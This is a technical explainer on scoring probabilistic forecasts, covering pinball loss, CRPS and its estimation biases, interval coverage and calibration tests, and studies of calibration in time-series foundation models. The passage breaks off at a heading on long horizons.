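Testers sometimes score a model's 0.9 quantile by its plain absolute error, as if it were a point forecast. This ranks the four forecasters in the wrong order.

| Forecaster | Stated 0.9 quantile | Expected absolute error | Expected pinball loss at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.28 | 1.376 | 0.175 |
| Narrow | 0.64 | 0.956 | 0.222 |
| Shifted | 2.28 | 2.289 | 0.232 |
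| Wide | 2.56 | 2.566 | 0.258 |

The narrow forecaster's 0.9 quantile forecast has a 31% lower absolute error than the ideal forecaster's. But the narrow forecaster's stated 0.9 quantile is really the 0.74 quantile, so demand exceeds it on about 26% of days instead of 10%. The ideal forecaster's pinball loss, however, is 21% lower than the narrow forecaster's.

A correct 0.9 quantile should be far above most outcomes, but absolute error treats that whole distance as a mistake. The ideal forecaster's 0.9 quantile is on average 6.9 kWh from the outcome. The best possible score, 0.798, goes to a forecaster who reports the true median as the 0.9 quantile. The true median also scores best at every other quantile level. Training all of a model's quantiles on absolute error would therefore push them toward the median and shrink the intervals between them to nothing.

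### What absolute error on the median cannot detect

Absolute error on the median is proper but not strictly proper, because it evaluates only one number from each distribution. The ideal, narrow and wide forecasters all have a median of 0, so they all have an expected absolute error of √(2/π) ≈ 0.798, and no amount of test data would separate them. Only the shifted forecaster does worse, with 1.167. The same applies to pinball loss at any single level τ, since many distributions share the same τ-quantile.

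Real models can also have almost the same loss at the median and differ in the tails. *Intermittent time series forecasting* (Damato, Rubattu et al., 2026) compared models on 30,490 series of daily Walmart item sales. At the median, three of the models had scaled pinball losses of 1.74, 1.75 and 1.76. At the 0.99 quantile, which matters more for deciding how much stock to hold, their losses were 1.39, 1.17 and 2.24.

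If a product sells on fewer than half of all days, its median demand is zero. *What Is the Best Point Forecast?* (Rostami-Tabar, 2026) points out that a forecaster minimizing MAE will then correctly predict zero every day, which is useless to a shop that has to order stock. Because the lower quantiles of such data are generally zero, Damato and colleagues score only levels from 0.5 to 0.99.

### Combining all the quantiles into the CRPS

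To test the whole distribution, a tester can add up pinball losses across levels. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is twice the pinball loss integrated over every level from 0 to 1:

CRPS = 2 ∫ (pinball loss of the τ-quantile at level τ) dτ.

It also has a definition in terms of the forecast's CDF, F. A perfect forecast of the outcome y would have a CDF that jumps from 0 to 1 at y. The CRPS is the squared gap between F and that step, integrated over all values t:

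CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1[t ≥ y])² dt,

where 1[t ≥ y] is 1 when t is at least y and 0 otherwise.

Splitting each pinball loss into small pieces along the line between the quantile and the outcome y shows that the two definitions agree. A point t above y lies on that line only for levels τ greater than F(t), and each of those levels contributes 1 − τ. Integrating 1 − τ from F(t) to 1 gives (1 − F(t))²/2. A point t below y lies on the line only for levels up to F(t), each contributing τ, which integrates to F(t)²/2. Doubling these results and integrating over all t gives the second formula.

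For the ideal forecaster, the expected pinball loss at level τ works out to the height of the standard normal curve at the τ-quantile. Writing φ for that curve, the expected CRPS is

2 ∫ φ(z)² dz = 1/√π ≈ 0.564.

The table gives the same calculation for the others and for a forecaster who predicts 20 kWh every day with complete certainty. It also includes a common approximation that averages the doubled pinball loss over nine quantile levels.

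| Forecaster | Absolute error of median | CRPS | CRPS in kWh | Nine-level average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.798 | 0.564 | 2.82 | 0.617 |
| Narrow | 0.798 | 0.610 | 3.05 | 0.657 |
| Wide | 0.798 | 0.656 | 3.28 | 0.712 |
| Certain of 20 kWh | 0.798 | 0.798 | 3.99 | 0.798 |
| Shifted | 1.167 | 0.835 | 4.18 | 0.912 |

The CRPS can distinguish between forecasters that tie on absolute error. A forecast's expected CRPS exceeds that of the true distribution by the squared difference between their CDFs, integrated over all values. This excess is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with finite means.

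The CRPS is in the units of the data. For a single-number forecast it equals the absolute error, as Bracher and colleagues note, because every quantile is then the same number. Testers can therefore compare point forecasts and distributions on one scale, but the CRPS puts point forecasts at a disadvantage. The forecaster who is certain of 20 kWh has the right median but scores 41% worse than the ideal forecaster, and also worse than the wide one.

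The CRPS also penalizes overconfidence much less than NLL does. If the home uses 50 kWh one day, 6 standard deviations above the mean, the narrow forecaster's CRPS is only 0.28 higher than the ideal forecaster's (5.72 versus 5.44), while its NLL is 53 nats higher. When the outcome is far from the forecast, the CRPS grows only in proportion to the distance, and it stays finite even if the forecast assigned the outcome zero probability. Bracher and colleagues say that whether such misses deserve an extreme penalty depends on the application, and that the CRPS can seem lenient in some.

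### Errors from using a few quantile levels

The CRPS has an exact formula for normal forecasts and many other standard distributions. For most modern models, however, evaluators have only quantiles or samples and must estimate the score. The common estimates are biased, and the bias can change which model ranks first.

Averaging over the levels 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 makes the ideal forecaster's score 9% too high, because it leaves out the levels near 0 and 1, where the pinball loss is smallest. With ten levels at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, the average is 0.568, less than 1% above the exact value. Drawing more samples from the model does not reduce the error, because it only improves the estimates of the quantiles being averaged.

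The nine-level average ranks the original four forecasters correctly, but it can misrank forecasters whose scores are closer. Suppose another forecaster has the right standard deviation but a mean of 21.9 kWh instead of 20. Its CRPS is 0.605, slightly better than the narrow forecaster's 0.610, but its nine-level average is 0.662, slightly worse than the narrow forecaster's 0.657. The order reverses because the nine levels leave out the extreme quantiles, where the narrow forecaster's errors are largest.

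Adding levels in the tails can reverse the bias. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of deaths and hospitalizations in the US, asked for 23 quantiles, including the 0.01, 0.025, 0.975 and 0.99 levels. Bracher and colleagues describe the average of the doubled pinball losses over these levels. It is called the weighted interval score because the losses at the two ends of an interval combine into an interval score. For the ideal forecaster this average is 0.503, 11% below the exact CRPS. A score of 0.55 would therefore be impressive on the nine-level average but mediocre on the Hub's.

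These averages are still proper scores for the quantiles they include, but they are not the exact CRPS, and scores that use different quantile levels are not comparable.

### Errors from using a few samples

For models that produce samples, testers often use another formula for the CRPS:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance from the forecast to the outcome. The second gives credit for the forecast's spread, so that an honest statement of uncertainty does not count as error.

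With M samples, the simplest estimate of the second term averages the distance over all M² pairs. M of those pairs match a sample with itself and have zero distance, so the estimate understates the forecast's spread and makes the CRPS too high on average. For a normal forecast with standard deviation s, the bias is s/(M√π). For the ideal forecaster, this is 5% of the score with 20 samples and 1% with 100.

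Because the bias is proportional to s, it favors narrow forecasts. With five samples, the ideal forecaster's expected score rises to 0.677 and the narrow one's to 0.666, so the narrow forecaster gets the better (lower) score. Leaving out the self-pairs and dividing by M(M − 1) removes the bias.

Another version of the formula uses ranks instead of pairs. It estimates the CRPS as the average of |x − y|, plus the average of x, minus twice the average of x·p, where p is the share of samples at or below x. If p counts the sample itself, the bias depends on the mean of the forecast as well as its spread. With 100 samples, the ideal forecaster's expected score falls from 2.82 to 2.65 kWh, which is 6% too low. If demand is measured as a difference from 20 kWh, the same formula gives a score 1% too high, even though moving the zero point should not change the CRPS. Computing p from only the other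 M − 1 samples fixes this.

### Weighted quantile loss

Large benchmarks include series in many different units, so they divide the losses by some measure of scale. Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT-Eval*, introduced a benchmark with 23 datasets and about 144,000 series. For each quantile level they compute the weighted quantile loss:

2 × (sum of pinball losses) / (sum of the absolute values of the outcomes).

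The weighted quantile loss is averaged over levels such as 0.1 to 0.9 and reported as an approximation of the CRPS. At the median, the loss is the total absolute error divided by the total of the outcomes.

In the running example the outcomes average 20 kWh, so the nine-level score is about 0.154 for the ideal forecaster, 0.164 for the narrow one, 0.178 for the wide one and 0.228 for the shifted one. The division does not change the order, because all the models are scored on the same outcomes. But the size of the score depends on where the scale starts. If demand is measured as a difference from 20 kWh, the same ideal forecasts score 0.774 instead of 0.154. A low weighted quantile loss may only mean that a series is far from zero compared with its variation.

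Aksu and colleagues also divide each model's score by the score of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier. A result below 1 means the model did better than that baseline. For point forecasts, the 2024 paper uses MAPE.

Two details of their test affect how to read the results. When a deep-learning model could not easily output a distribution, they treated its point forecast as a single sample, so its CRPS was its absolute error. They also drew only 20 samples from the Chronos models, and estimating nine quantiles from so few would raise even an ideal forecaster's nine-level score by about 5%. On the benchmark's short-horizon tasks, the four best models scored between 0.586 and 0.602, a range of less than 3%. Three of them were versions of Chronos, so a different number of samples might have changed their lead over the fourth.

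### Mean absolute scaled error

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) is another way to remove units. It divides the MAE on the test data by the average error that a naive forecast makes on the training data:

MASE = MAE / (average of |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ| over the training data).

Here m is the length of a season, such as 7 for daily data with a weekly pattern, or 1 if there is no season. Dividing by a constant does not change which forecast is best, so the median minimizes expected MASE just as it minimizes expected MAE.

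If demand is independent from day to day, as in the running example, consecutive days differ by 5.64 kWh on average. The ideal, narrow and wide forecasters then all have a MASE of 0.71, and the shifted forecaster has 1.03. Like MAE, MASE evaluates only the median, so it can't distinguish forecasters that differ only in spread.

Unlike the weighted quantile loss, MASE does not depend on where zero lies on the scale, because it uses only differences between values. It is unreliable when the training data barely change, because its denominator is then close to zero.

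Damato and colleagues extend the idea to other quantiles. They divide the pinball loss on the test data by the loss that the training data's own quantile has on the training data. A scaled score above 1 does not always mean that a model is worse than its baseline. In their results on daily sales from an online store, the baseline itself, the training data's median, scored 3.07 at the 0.5 level because the test period was much harder to predict than the training period. On such data, a fairer comparison divides each model's loss by the baseline's loss on the same test outcomes.

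## How do you check whether stated intervals are honest?

Pinball loss and the CRPS rank forecasts, but the forecast with the best score may still be poorly calibrated. A forecast is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so about 90% of outcomes should fall inside its 90% intervals.

### Coverage of intervals and quantiles

*Scoring rules in scoringutils* (Bosse, 2025), the documentation of a forecast-scoring software package, defines two kinds of coverage. Interval coverage is the share of outcomes inside a central interval, and quantile coverage is the share of outcomes below a stated quantile. The table gives both for the four forecasters' 90% intervals, which run from the 0.05 to the 0.95 quantile.

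| Forecaster | 90% interval in kWh | Outcomes inside | Below the 0.05 quantile | Below the 0.95 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 11.8 to 28.2 | 90% | 5% | 95% |
| Wide | 3.6 to 36.4 | 99.9% | 0.05% | 99.95% |
| Shifted | 16.8 to 33.2 | 73.6% | 26.0% | 99.6% |
| Narrow | 15.9 to 24.1 | 58.9% | 20.5% | 79.5% |

Interval coverage alone can miss errors that cancel out. Suppose another forecaster's 90% interval runs from 8.4 to 26.7 kWh. These are the true 0.01 and 0.91 quantiles, so the interval covers 90% of outcomes even though both ends are too low. Demand exceeds the upper end on 9% of days instead of 5%, which matters to a utility that plans its supply around the upper end. Measuring how often demand falls below the lower end and how often it exceeds the upper end reveals the error.

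Checking a single quantile is not enough either. The narrow and wide forecasters both have a median with exactly 50% coverage.

### How precise is a coverage figure?

Each outcome is either inside the interval or outside it, so with n independent outcomes and true coverage c, the standard error of the measured coverage is

√(c(1 − c)/n).

For a 90% interval, the standard error of measured coverage is 3 percentage points with 100 independent outcomes and 0.95 with 1,000. If correlation between misses reduces the effective sample size of those 1,000 outcomes to 149, the standard error rises to about 2.5 points. A measured coverage of 86% would be strong evidence of overconfidence with 1,000 independent outcomes, since it is more than four standard errors below 90%. With an effective sample size of 149, it is only 1.6 standard errors below and could easily be due to chance.

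Small errors in coverage take a lot of data to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a 90% interval actually covers only 88% of outcomes, a tester needs roughly 1,900 independent outcomes.

Extreme quantiles are even harder to check. *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates* (Lopez, 1998) describes how US bank regulators checked forecasts of the daily loss that a bank should exceed on only 1% of days. They counted how many of the last 250 days had losses above the forecast. Up to four such days were acceptable, while five or more raised the bank's capital requirement. If days are independent, a bank with a correct model has an 11% chance of reaching five, and a bank whose losses exceed the forecast twice as often as they should has a 44% chance of staying at four or fewer.

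### Checking every quantile at once

The probability integral transform (PIT) of an outcome y is F(y), the forecast CDF at the value that occurred. If the home uses 25 kWh, the ideal forecaster's PIT is 0.84. The PIT is at most p exactly when the outcome is at or below the forecast's p-quantile. For a correct continuous forecast, this happens with probability p, so the PITs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and their histogram is flat. Diebold, Gunther and Tay proposed testing forecasts this way in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management* (1998).

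Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, explain how to read histograms that are not flat. With ten bins, each should hold 10% of the outcomes, and the three flawed forecasters produce the following shapes:

- The narrow forecaster's histogram is U-shaped, with 26% of outcomes in each end bin and 5% in each of the two middle bins. Too many outcomes fall in the tails of its forecasts.
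- The wide forecaster's histogram has a hump, with 19% in each middle bin and 0.5% in each end bin.
- The shifted forecaster's histogram slopes down from 39% in the lowest bin to 1% in the highest, because its forecasts are too high. Forecasts that are too low produce the opposite slope.

The histogram also shows the coverage of central intervals. For example, the share of outcomes in the middle eight of the ten bins is the coverage of the 80% interval. If a model outputs only nine quantiles, the tester can count the outcomes in each of the ten ranges they define. For models that output samples, weather forecasters use a similar histogram of each outcome's rank among the samples.

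A U shape can come from bias that changes sign as well as from forecasts that are too narrow. If a forecaster has the right spread but is 5 kWh too high on half the days and 5 kWh too low on the rest, each end bin holds 20% of outcomes and each middle bin about 6%. Widening the intervals would flatten the histogram but leave the bias in place.

Small bumps may also be noise. With an effective sample size of 149, each bin's share has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so a bar at 6% or 14% is no cause for concern.

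### Calibrated but uninformative

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery also show that a flat histogram doesn't make a forecast good. In their simulation, the outcome is X plus independent noise, and X and the noise both follow N(0,1). For the home, X could be the effect of the weather on demand. One forecaster knows X each day and forecasts a normal distribution with mean X and standard deviation 1. Another ignores X and always forecasts a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation √2, which is the correct distribution of outcomes over all days.

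| | Knows X | Ignores X |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 90% interval | 90% | 90% |
| Width of 90% interval | 3.29 | 4.65 |
| Expected NLL | 1.419 | 1.766 |
| Expected CRPS | 0.564 | 0.798 |

Both forecasters are calibrated, so average coverage cannot distinguish them, however much data we collect. The forecaster who knows X has a lower NLL, by ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.347 nats per day.

Forecasts can have a flat histogram while being wrong every day. Gneiting and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who knows X but reports an equal mixture of the true distribution and a copy shifted one unit up or down at random. Over many days the errors cancel exactly in the histogram. This forecaster's 90% intervals covered 90.1% of 10,000 simulated outcomes, but the average NLL was 1.53, against 1.41 for a forecaster who reported the true distribution.

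This can matter in practice because models that ignore useful information are fairly common, though some researchers doubt that it matters much. Taylor (2020), in *A Strategic Predictive Distribution for Tests of Probabilistic Calibration*, cites James Mitchell and Kenneth Wallis's objection that these examples, in which each day is independent of the last, bear little resemblance to real time series. That is a fair criticism of the artificial forecasters.

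Gneiting and colleagues recommend maximizing sharpness subject to calibration. Sharpness is how narrow the predictive distributions are, and it depends only on the forecasts. Among calibrated forecasters, they prefer the one with the narrowest distributions.

This principle can go wrong if the tester checks calibration only on average. Suppose demand has a standard deviation of 1 kWh on half of days and 10 kWh on the other half, and everyone knows which days are which. Correct 90% intervals have an average width of 18.1 kWh. A forecaster who instead covers 99% of outcomes on calm days and 81% on volatile ones also averages 90% coverage, but with an average width of 15.7 kWh. The principle would favor these narrower intervals, even though they miss 19% of outcomes on volatile days, when the risk is greatest. Gneiting and colleagues recognize the problem and construct a forecaster with evenly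 spread PITs whose distributions have less total variance than the true ones.

### The interval score

The interval score combines width and misses in one number. For a central interval from l to u with nominal coverage 1 − α, it is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the interval),

where the distance is zero if the outcome is inside. Lower is better. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each kWh by which the outcome misses the interval adds 20. The ideal forecaster scores 16.4 on a day when demand is inside its interval and 56.4 when demand is 2 kWh beyond either end.

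Bosse explains that the score is a rescaled sum of pinball losses. With pinball loss as defined earlier, the score is 2/α times the sum of the losses at the interval's two ends, so the correct quantiles minimize the expected score.

| Forecaster | Width of 90% interval | Average penalty for misses | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 16.4 | 4.2 | 20.6 |
| Narrow | 8.2 | 23.1 | 31.3 |
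| Shifted | 16.4 | 15.8 | 32.2 |
| Wide | 32.9 | 0.0 | 32.9 |

All figures are in kWh. Reporting the two parts separately shows what is wrong with each forecast, since the wide forecaster's loss comes almost entirely from width and the narrow one's mainly from misses. In *An Interval–Score ROC Curve for Assessment, Calibration and Ensembling of Probabilistic Forecasts*, Milanesi, Capelletti and colleagues (2026) plot average width against average miss distance for all of a model's central intervals, from widest to narrowest. They prove that no other forecaster can beat the true distribution on both at once.

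The interval score also ranks the calm-and-volatile example correctly. The correct intervals average 22.7 kWh, while the narrower ones with uneven coverage average 24.6.

Simpler ways of combining width and coverage can rank a useless forecast above an ideal one. Suppose a tester scores each interval by its width, plus a fixed 10 kWh if it misses, with lower scores being better. The ideal forecaster's 90% intervals then score 17.4 kWh on average, but a forecaster who gives a single point every day, and always misses, scores only 10 kWh. Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018), in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*, call this the Casella paradox. The interval score avoids it because its penalty grows with the size of the miss.

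The interval score compares forecasters fairly only if they all report the same pair of quantiles. For skewed data, the shortest 90% interval is not the central one. If outcomes follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the central interval runs from 0.05 to 3.00 and the shortest from 0 to 2.30. Both cover exactly 90%, but the shortest interval scores 4.30 and the central one 3.97, where lower is better. A forecaster asked only for "a 90% interval" could therefore get a worse score by giving the shortest one. Askanazi and colleagues conclude that comparing intervals based on unknown quantiles may be impossible, and recommend asking for full distributions instead. Where a model can supply only quantiles, testers can avoid the problem by specifying central intervals in advance.

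### Misses that come in clusters

Average coverage can hide periods when the intervals are unreliable. The forecaster who ignores X covers 98% of outcomes on days when X is 0, but only 63% when X is 2. In the simulation X changes at random each day, so the misses are scattered. If X were a weather variable, it would often stay high for several days and the misses would cluster.

Christoffersen and Pelletier (2003) point out in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk* that large losses in quick succession are more likely to bankrupt a bank than the same losses spread over time. They cite records from six large US banks whose losses exceeded the forecast limits less often than expected overall, but appeared to do so in clusters, sometimes at several banks at once.

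Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, noted that most researchers had tested only average coverage, and developed a two-part test that also checks whether misses cluster. The test uses a record of which outcomes fell outside the interval. If one-step-ahead 1 − α intervals have correct coverage, each outcome should miss with probability α, regardless of earlier misses.

The coverage part compares the observed miss rate π with α. If n₁ of n outcomes miss, the log-likelihood of a miss rate p is

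ℓ(p) = n₁ ln p + (n − n₁) ln(1 − p),

and the test statistic is 2(ℓ(π) − ℓ(α)). The independence part estimates one miss rate for days after a miss and another for days after a hit. Its statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood from using these two rates instead of a single one. At the 5% significance level and with a large sample, each statistic should stay below 3.84, and their sum below 5.99.

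Suppose a 90% interval misses on exactly 100 of 1,000 days, so the coverage statistic is 0. If it misses on 20% of the days after a miss but only 8.9% of the days after a hit, the independence statistic is 10.2. The test rejects the intervals even though their average coverage is exactly 90%.

The test often fails to detect problems in short samples. Lopez simulated 250 days of returns with changing volatility and tested forecasts of the 1% quantile. One model had the right average variance but assumed the variance was constant. The coverage test rejected this model in 21% of simulations and the combined test in 25%. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence of good intervals when misses are rare.

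The independence part also tests only whether a miss depends on the previous day. Christoffersen and Pelletier propose testing the gaps between misses instead. If a 90% interval is correct, the average gap is 10 days, and the chance of a miss tomorrow does not depend on how long ago the last one was. Clustering produces too many short gaps and too many long ones. In many realistic simulations, their test detected bad models more often than Christoffersen's.

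Christoffersen's approach can also be unsuitable when volatility follows regular cycles. Clements and Taylor (2003) found this in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data* and used a regression-based test instead.

In forecasts made several steps ahead, some clustering of misses is normal even when the intervals are correct, because one surprise, such as a family leaving home, can affect the rest of the forecast window. Misses by a correct h-step forecast can be related if they are fewer than h days apart, so a tester can apply the independence test to every h-th forecast or use a test that allows for this dependence.

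### Coverage over time

A simpler check is to plot coverage over a moving window. Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, compute coverage over each run of 100 consecutive forecasts. They found that three foundation models' 80% intervals for daily bike rentals covered close to 80% of the actual values overall but less than 60% in some periods.

They summarize the plot with one score, the root-mean-square difference between each window's coverage and the nominal level. If misses are independent, a correct 80% interval would score about 0.04 rather than zero because of sampling error, so 0.05 is good and 0.15 is poor.

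*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) also reports the worst local error, which can reveal a short failure that an average would hide. But even a correct forecast looks bad in the worst of many windows. The lowest coverage of a correct 90% interval is typically about 85% among ten separate windows of 100 independent outcomes.

Local checks are especially useful for conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors to set interval widths. Some conformal methods widen the interval after a miss and narrow it after a hit, which keeps long-run coverage near the target. *conformalForecast* (2026) notes that this does not ensure correct coverage at each forecast origin, in every local window or for a whole forecast path. If 30 daily intervals each have 90% coverage and misses are independent, all 30 outcomes fall inside their intervals about 4% of the time.

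No method can guarantee the right coverage under every condition without assumptions about the data. According to *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024), doing so for every possible value of continuous inputs would require intervals of infinite expected length. In practice, testers can check only the conditions they think of, such as weekends, cold spells or days when the model gives unusually narrow intervals.

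### Forecasts designed to pass

A forecaster can pass coverage tests without knowing anything about the data. Taylor describes a trick by Robert Engle and Simone Manganelli for the τ-quantile. Each day the forecaster chooses at random, giving an impossibly high value with probability τ and an impossibly low one otherwise. Outcomes then fall below the forecast with the right frequency, and the misses are independent, so the forecasts pass Christoffersen's test.

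Taylor extends the trick to whole distributions. The forecaster draws a random number u between 0 and 1 each day, then puts probability u on an impossibly low value and the rest on an impossibly high one. The CDF equals u everywhere in between, so the PIT is u whatever the outcome. The PIT histogram is therefore flat, and the PITs are independent.

Proper scores expose both tricks. If the home's 0.9 quantile forecast is 520 kWh on 90% of days and −480 kWh on the rest, its expected pinball loss is 90 kWh, compared with 0.88 kWh for the ideal forecaster. Taylor is nevertheless concerned about the weakness, because some researchers test only calibration, and a method that behaves this way only part of the time might still score competitively.

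The remedy is to check whether misses depend on the forecast itself. In Engle and Manganelli's trick, anyone who sees the forecast knows which side of it the outcome will fall on, so they test whether the forecast value helps predict misses. Taylor similarly adds the forecast's median to a standard test of PITs.

This kind of check also finds errors in ordinary models. Fosten, Gutknecht and Pohle (2024), in *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality*, regress the outcome's quantile on the forecast quantile, which should give an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. They tested a common volatility model's forecasts of large losses on the S&P 500, one to ten trading days ahead. The forecasts tended to understate risk in calm periods and overstate it in stressful ones, and the errors were larger at longer horizons and for more extreme quantiles.

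## How well calibrated are current forecasting models?

The best time-series foundation models are fairly well calibrated on average over short horizons. They are less reliable at particular forecast steps, for unusually high or low predictions, and at long horizons. Two studies of these models agree more closely in their measurements than in their conclusions. Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, concluded that the models are well calibrated, while *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* reported widespread miscalibration.

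### Probabilistic calibration error

Both studies use the probabilistic calibration error (PCE). For each quantile level from 0.1 to 0.9, it compares the level with the share of outcomes at or below the stated quantile, then averages the nine absolute differences:

PCE = average over τ of |share of outcomes at or below the τ-quantile − τ|.

The score runs from 0 to 0.5. Adler and colleagues loosely regard values below 0.05 as much better calibrated than values above 0.15.

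PCE does not show the direction of an error, so they also compute a centered calibration error (CCE). This is the nominal coverage minus the actual coverage, averaged over the central 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% intervals. A positive value means the intervals cover too little.

| Forecaster | PCE | CCE |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow | 0.099 | +0.222 |
| Wide | 0.110 | −0.248 |
| Shifted | 0.282 | +0.155 |

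The shifted forecaster has the right spread but still gets a positive CCE, so a positive value can come from bias as well as from overconfidence.

A PCE of 0.05 is large enough to matter. Forecasts with the right median but only 73% of the right spread have a PCE of about 0.05, and their 80% intervals cover just 65% of outcomes. Forecasts with the right spread but a mean 0.8 kWh too high have the same PCE, although their 80% intervals cover 79% of outcomes.

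### Five models on six datasets

Adler and colleagues tested the foundation models Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong without further training. They compared them with ARIMA, a classical statistical model, and N-BEATS, a neural network that they trained on each dataset. All the models forecast 64 steps ahead. As far as the researchers knew, none of the foundation models had seen the test datasets in pretraining, except for two that had seen the store sales.

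| Dataset | PCE of the five foundation models | N-BEATS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly online reviews | 0.012–0.015 | 0.061 | 0.176 |
| Daily store sales | 0.031–0.052 | 0.108 | 0.131 |
| Blood glucose | 0.031–0.050 | 0.092 | 0.141 |
| Heart rate | 0.048–0.077 | 0.121 | 0.204 |
| Daily crime reports | 0.014–0.035 | 0.103 | 0.168 |
| Monthly patents | 0.154–0.259 | 0.242 | 0.247 |

The foundation models scored near or below 0.05 on every dataset except patents, where every model did badly. No foundation model was clearly the best.

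The models also showed no shared tendency toward overconfidence or underconfidence, again except on patents, where they all had a positive CCE. But TiRex's intervals covered slightly too much on all five of the other datasets, and YingLong's covered too little on four of them. Adler and colleagues note that image and text models, by contrast, are often overconfident. They suggest that the forecasting models do better because their training minimizes quantile loss, which rewards calibration.

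The comparison with ARIMA is less convincing. On artificial data made of independent normal noise, the foundation models had a PCE of 0.004 to 0.012, while ARIMA had 0.122. ARIMA's intervals were about twice as wide as they should have been, and its CCE of −0.244 nearly matches the wide forecaster's. An ARIMA model can describe such noise exactly, so a correctly fitted one should be almost perfectly calibrated. The excess width probably comes from how the study produced ARIMA's intervals, and the same problem may exaggerate the foundation models' lead on the real data too.

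Adler and colleagues also replaced the final layer of each foundation model to test whether the form of the output affects calibration. Quantiles, Student-t distributions and mixtures of distributions gave similar calibration. Normal distributions did worse and were consistently underconfident, perhaps because outliers in the training data had widened them.

### Errors that cancel

The 2026 study tested 14 models on 55 dataset configurations from GIFT-Eval, where a configuration is a dataset at one sampling frequency. It measured calibration in three increasingly strict ways:

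- Pooled error combines all the steps of the forecast window before comparing coverage with the nominal level. Adler and colleagues measured calibration this way.
- Per-step error is the PCE at each forecast step, averaged over the steps.
- Value-conditioned error also compares only forecasts with similar predicted values. For instance, among all the days when a model puts the 0.9 quantile of demand near 40 kWh, demand should be at or below that value 90% of the time.

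Each error is at least as large as the one before it, because errors in opposite directions cancel less. If a model's 0.9 quantile covers 95% of outcomes one day ahead and 85% two days ahead, the pooled coverage is 90%. The pooled error at that level is therefore zero, but the per-step error is 0.05.

| Model | Pooled | Per-step | Value-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | 0.048 | 0.078 | 0.123 |
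| TiRex | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.116 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.064 | 0.092 | 0.123 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.074 | 0.101 | 0.125 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | 0.102 | 0.124 | 0.149 |
| Sundial | 0.147 | 0.168 | 0.196 |
| Average of all 14 models | 0.069 | 0.097 | 0.131 |

Per-step error is 40% higher than pooled error on average, but the difference was much larger for Moirai-Small's forecasts of hourly traffic speeds in Seattle, which had a pooled error of only 0.008 and a per-step error of 0.098. Coverage rose and fell with the time of day, with errors of up to 38 percentage points that canceled out over the 48 steps. These errors would not cancel out for someone using only the forecast for the morning rush hour.

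Errors can also cancel between low and high predictions. When Moirai-Small predicted peaks in air pollution, 27% of outcomes fell below its 0.1 quantile, compared with 2% when its predictions were lowest. In five-minute data on Seattle traffic, 29% of actual speeds were above Chronos-T5-Small's 0.9 quantile when it predicted congestion, compared with 4% when it predicted the fastest traffic. Both models had pooled errors of about 0.03 or less. Their forecasts were too extreme in both directions, so their prediction intervals were least reliable for the pollution peaks and traffic jams that users probably care about most.

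Some of the increase from one measure to the next is noise. With 50 independent windows, even a perfect forecast would have a measured per-step error of about 0.05, because the observed coverage at each step varies by chance. With 1,000 windows, the error would be about 0.01. The 40% figure includes this noise. To check whether the differences were real, the researchers compared them with simulated results in which coverage did not depend on the step or the predicted value. The gap between pooled and per-step error was significant in 82% of the model–dataset pairs they could test, and the gap between per-step and value-conditioned error was significant in 65%, compared with about 5% expected by chance in each case.

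Repeated values can also inflate the measured calibration error. Solar output at night is always zero, so every quantile of a perfect forecast is zero and covers 100% of outcomes. But leaving out the datasets with many repeated values reduced the average gap between per-step and value-conditioned error only from 0.035 to 0.033. The value-conditioned measure may also miss some errors, because its estimation method detects only coverage that rises with the predicted value.

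Sundial had the worst calibration by all three measures. Its nominal 80% intervals covered only 40% of outcomes, fewer than the narrow forecaster's 48%. Drawing 500 samples per forecast instead of 100 barely changed its errors, so the number of samples was not the cause. Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026) found a similar problem in a smaller independent test, reported in *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*. They used recent data on Poland's electricity demand, which the models could not have seen in pretraining, and Sundial's 80% intervals covered only about 35% of outcomes.

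### Why the two verdicts differ

Pooled errors are similar in the two main studies. Averaged over all six of Adler and colleagues' datasets, including patents, PCE is 0.056 for TiRex and 0.058 for Chronos-Bolt. In the 2026 study, it is about 0.050 for both models. Adler and colleagues treated patents as an exception and emphasized the other five datasets, where TiRex averages 0.029. The 2026 study, with 55 configurations, includes more of the difficult cases.

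The results also depend on which models each study tested. Adler and colleagues tested only models that output quantiles, which were among the best calibrated in the later study. They did not test Sundial or Chronos-T5, the two families with the largest calibration errors in that study. Chronos-T5 is trained to minimize negative log-likelihood over bins, so its large errors also suggest that a proper training loss does not ensure calibration.

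The studies also set different standards. Adler and colleagues mainly tested whether foundation models were better calibrated than two baselines, using pooled error. The 2026 study tested whether a user could rely on the stated probabilities at a given step or for a given prediction. A model can be better calibrated than both baselines and still give unreliable probabilities for particular steps or predictions.

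### Long horizons

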